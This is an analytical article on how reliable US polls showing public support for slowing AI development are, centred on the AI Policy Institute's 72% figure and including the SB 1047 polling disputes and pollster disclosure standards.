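| Poll | Slow down | Same pace | Faster | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% | 17% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | 72% | No such answer listed | 12% | 16% |

The exact match at 72% is partly luck, since the two polls had different wording, dates and respondents. But we would expect the figures to be close if people who were happy with the current pace chose "slow down" when the only alternative was to go faster. In that case, 72% of voters didn't want AI to speed up, and only about a third wanted it to go slower than it was going. A third may be too low. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey that also let people say the pace was fine, 49% said it was too fast, though that is still short of a majority.

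The gap also narrows when pollsters present arguments for both sides. For *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, a January 2024 survey, Verasight told US adults that some people want faster development because the technology "makes our lives better and our economies richer", while others want it slower because "it poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". Respondents then placed themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down). The results showed 47% on the slower side, including 24% who chose 7, with 29% at the midpoint and 24% on the faster side. That is a lead of two to one, compared with six to one in AIPI's poll. The progressive pollster Data for Progress also tested opposing messages, and 56% agreed with the one for slowing and 35% with the one against.

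AIPI gave voters no argument for developing AI quickly when it asked the question that produced the 72% figure, and many of them may not have already had one in mind.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey showed how much the alternative offered in a poll question affects the answers. It asked voters about banning local data centers, with identical wording for the ban each time. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but by 38% when the alternative was data centers with guardrails.

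### Whether people were just agreeing

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, is a smaller problem for this figure. The Sentience Institute tested for it by asking about support for regulation that slows AI development and, separately, about opposition to it. It found 71% support and 37% opposition. These add up to 108%, so some people must have been inclined to agree with either wording.

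Suppose this inclination raised both results equally. If nobody was undecided, it added four points to each result, and real support was 67%. If 10% were undecided, it added nine points to each, and real support was 62%, with 28% opposed. The correction is noticeable but still leaves a clear majority in support.

The correction applies to AIPI's agree-or-disagree items, such as the one on stopping or significantly slowing AI progress, but not to the 72%.

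### Later polls with similar results

Other pollsters have found similar majorities, which suggests that the 72% was not only a quirk of AIPI's wording or sample. Two examples from 2025 are the Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* and the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall described in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. In 2026, YouGov asked about the pace of AI for The Economist, and the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked about it in a poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

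| Poll | Slower or more careful | In between or unsure | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77%: companies should create AI slowly and "get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs" | None | 23%: quickly, "even at the price of mistakes along the way" |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | 80%: the government should keep its safety and security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 11% unsure | 9%: develop AI "as quickly as possible", even with fewer such rules |
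| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | 65%: advancing too quickly | 22%: about the right pace | 1%: too slowly |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders), 2026 | 64%: "too fast" | 27%: "about right" | 8%: "too slow" |

The two 2025 questions are weaker evidence of support for slowing AI than their percentages suggest. Both paired speed with a drawback, either mistakes or weaker safety rules, and few people will choose mistakes. They resemble AIPI's question about going "slowly and deliberately" more than the one behind the 72%. Gallup also found that 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish for slower American development.

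The 2026 results are stronger evidence against the critics. Nearly two-thirds of respondents still thought AI was moving too fast, even though both questions had a middle option and neither made speed sound reckless. On this evidence, "most Americans think AI is going too fast" is a fair summary for 2026. It is less clear that the summary was fair in 2023, when the comparable results were 33% and 49%.

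Opinion may well have shifted between those years, but the questions are too different to measure the change. Even two similar YouGov questions, asked about three weeks apart in May 2026, gave 71% and 65%. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, which could have measured the shift.

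### Why "too fast" is not support for a law

A person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a law to slow it down. They might want companies to slow down voluntarily, which is all the Axios Harris question covered. They might also expect the government to do the job badly. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 63% of the American public thought regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them.

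Gallup's question is closer to policy, but it was about maintaining rules and did not cover which ones. People who chose safety rules "even if" development slowed were willing to accept delay, which differs from wanting delay for its own sake. A lawmaker could satisfy them with testing requirements that did not slow development.

Even direct support for a policy can mean less than it seems. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a September survey published by the Future of Life Institute, described "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI in some detail before asking about policy. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Yet regulating advanced AI like ordinary software was more popular than the pause. At least a quarter of adults must therefore have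 supported both proposals, which was possible because they judged each one separately instead of choosing between them.

### How much people cared

In 2023, fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. In another survey that year, an estimated 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, the same percentage that wanted to slow down AI in AIPI's poll.

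Even after three years of rapid progress in AI, few Americans considered it the country's most important problem. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name that problem, and the category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that fewer than 1% named it in June and July 2026, and 1% did in August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named inflation. The technology category is wider than AI, so the share for AI alone could be lower. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may have said "jobs" instead, but only 1% gave that answer.

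Asking people to rank a list of issues produces a similar result. The political scientist Andy Hall, in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), noted that AI came 29th in a survey by the pollster David Shor. Hall wrote of "a big leap from negative sentiment to meaningful political action" and gave social media as an example, since Americans have disliked it for ten years without much political result. He expects a real backlash only once unemployment moves by about two percentage points and people blame AI for it.

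Hall was writing about AI polling in general, but this objection is a bigger problem for AIPI's strategy than the others, because AIPI wanted politicians to see a slowdown as a way to win votes. There is some evidence against the objection. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which opposes barring states from regulating AI, found that Americans were willing to vote against candidates over it. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. But both results are about what people say they would do or expect to happen, and Gallup's result is harder to inflate because respondents have to think of AI unprompted.

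The 72% figure is still somewhat informative despite the issue's low salience. Most people have no settled opinion on most policies, and a quick reaction against faster AI is some evidence of how they would react if the issue became prominent. It is weaker evidence of whether they would keep that opinion after a year of advertisements from both sides.

### The comparison with factory farming

Some skeptics compare AI polls with polls in which almost half of US adults support a ban on factory farming. Nearly all respondents in those polls presumably still buy meat, so the skeptics conclude that people readily agree with an idea in a survey without supporting any serious policy to carry it out.

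Survey researchers have replied that the gap should be smaller for AI because a pause, unlike a ban on factory farming, would not take away something most respondents want and buy. They add that people may overstate their opposition to factory farming because they feel they ought to oppose it. The researchers looked briefly for the same pressure in answers about AI and found no evidence of it in either direction.

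The first reason is good for a pause on advanced research, which would leave existing products alone. It is weaker for the 72% question, because slowing "deployment" could delay products people want. The more important difference is that support fell to around 15% when the researchers repeated the factory farming polls, while pollsters who have asked again about the speed of AI have kept finding that more people want it slower than want it faster.

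### What people meant by "AI"

"Artificial intelligence" can mean a chatbot, a fitness tracker or a machine smarter than any human. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, a question taken from the pollster Ipsos. 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered.

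The answers depended more on whether people considered effects on individuals or on society than on which technology they pictured. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who mentioned some effect on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

The way people thought about AI may not have caused their answers. Someone who already dislikes AI may mention society because the good objections are about society. Second Raven also recommends AI-assisted interviews to fix the problem it found. But the result suggests one way to reconcile the 72% with the popularity of chatbots. A question about the country's "development and deployment" of AI probably makes people think about society, where they are more pessimistic, rather than the tool that helps them write emails.

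Pollsters can reduce this problem by defining the technology, as Bryson Gillette did, and by letting people decline to answer. A survey researcher told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that the researcher's team often offers "Not sure" as an answer to questions about AI, and that around a fifth of people choose it on some questions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and advised particular caution when using survey results for strategy and decisions, as AIPI set out to do.

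### AIPI's wording and the SB 1047 polls

The best-documented dispute about the wording of AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polls came in 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety measures from developers of large AI models. In July, 59% of respondents to AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The question included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as opponents' charges of "fear mongering" and "red tape". Two later AIPI polls put support at 65% and then 70%, according to the magazine The American Prospect.

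In August a Chamber of Commerce poll found the reverse, with 28% in support of the bill and 46% opposed (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The question included the claim that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't "implement orders from state bureaucrats", and no argument in favor of the bill. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen".

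AIPI then wrote a new poll together with an opponent of the bill, Dean Ball, who was at the time a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and skeptical of AI regulation. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* explains that this followed "criticism of past public opinion research" on the bill, without naming the critics. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* described it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on a method before seeing the results. In September 1,018 likely voters answered three versions of the basic question:

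- After a description of the bill and short arguments, with the opponents' first, 62% supported it and 25% opposed it.
- After a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with its supporters and 28% with its opponents.
- After lists of prominent people and groups on each side, along with their reasons, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

The first result is close to AIPI's own July result, which suggests that the July question was reasonably fair. But the lead shrank from 37 points to 15 as voters learned more about the other side, and AIPI put the largest lead in its headline.

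None of this is direct evidence against the 72% figure, which came from a different questionnaire a year earlier. It does show that wording affects results most when the question is complicated and unfamiliar. Most voters hadn't studied the bill, and their measured support for it ranged from 28% to 70% within a few months. On the simple choice between slower and faster AI, the size of the lead varies a lot, but slower has won in every poll described here.

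Complaints about loaded questions are common in AI polling. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) to a Blue Rose Research survey that described an economy "already rigged for the elite" before asking for people's views. That criticism doesn't fit the 72% question, which consisted of two plain statements. Even when the Institute for Family Studies tried to word its questions neutrally, several respondents told it that the survey was biased in favor of AI.

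### What pollsters are expected to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research doesn't forbid advocacy groups from commissioning polls or choosing which results to promote. Its code of ethics relies on disclosure. Anyone who releases results should state:

- who sponsored the research and who carried it out, and where the money came from if not from the sponsor
- the exact wording of the questions, with any earlier text that could have influenced the answers
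- the population, the way the pollster recruited the sample, and its size
- the dates and the method of interviewing
- how the pollster weighted the results.

The code allows a margin of error for opt-in samples only if pollsters describe in detail the model and assumptions behind it. Gallup (2026) provides a good example of disclosure for a random sample in a July 2026 document that explains how it selected telephone numbers and which characteristics it used for weighting.

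AIPI did fairly well by this standard in 2023, though it did not explain the weighting or the basis for the margin of error in its short note on method. In its more thorough June 2026 report, AIPI names the company that supplied the opt-in panels, lists the five characteristics it used for weighting, and explains that it gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

The code binds the association's members, but not the journalists and advocates who later repeat a number. Some are careful anyway. Dreksler and colleagues, for example, cited AIPI's result on international regulation and specified that the respondents were voters who had first read arguments for each side, though they did not name AIPI in the text.
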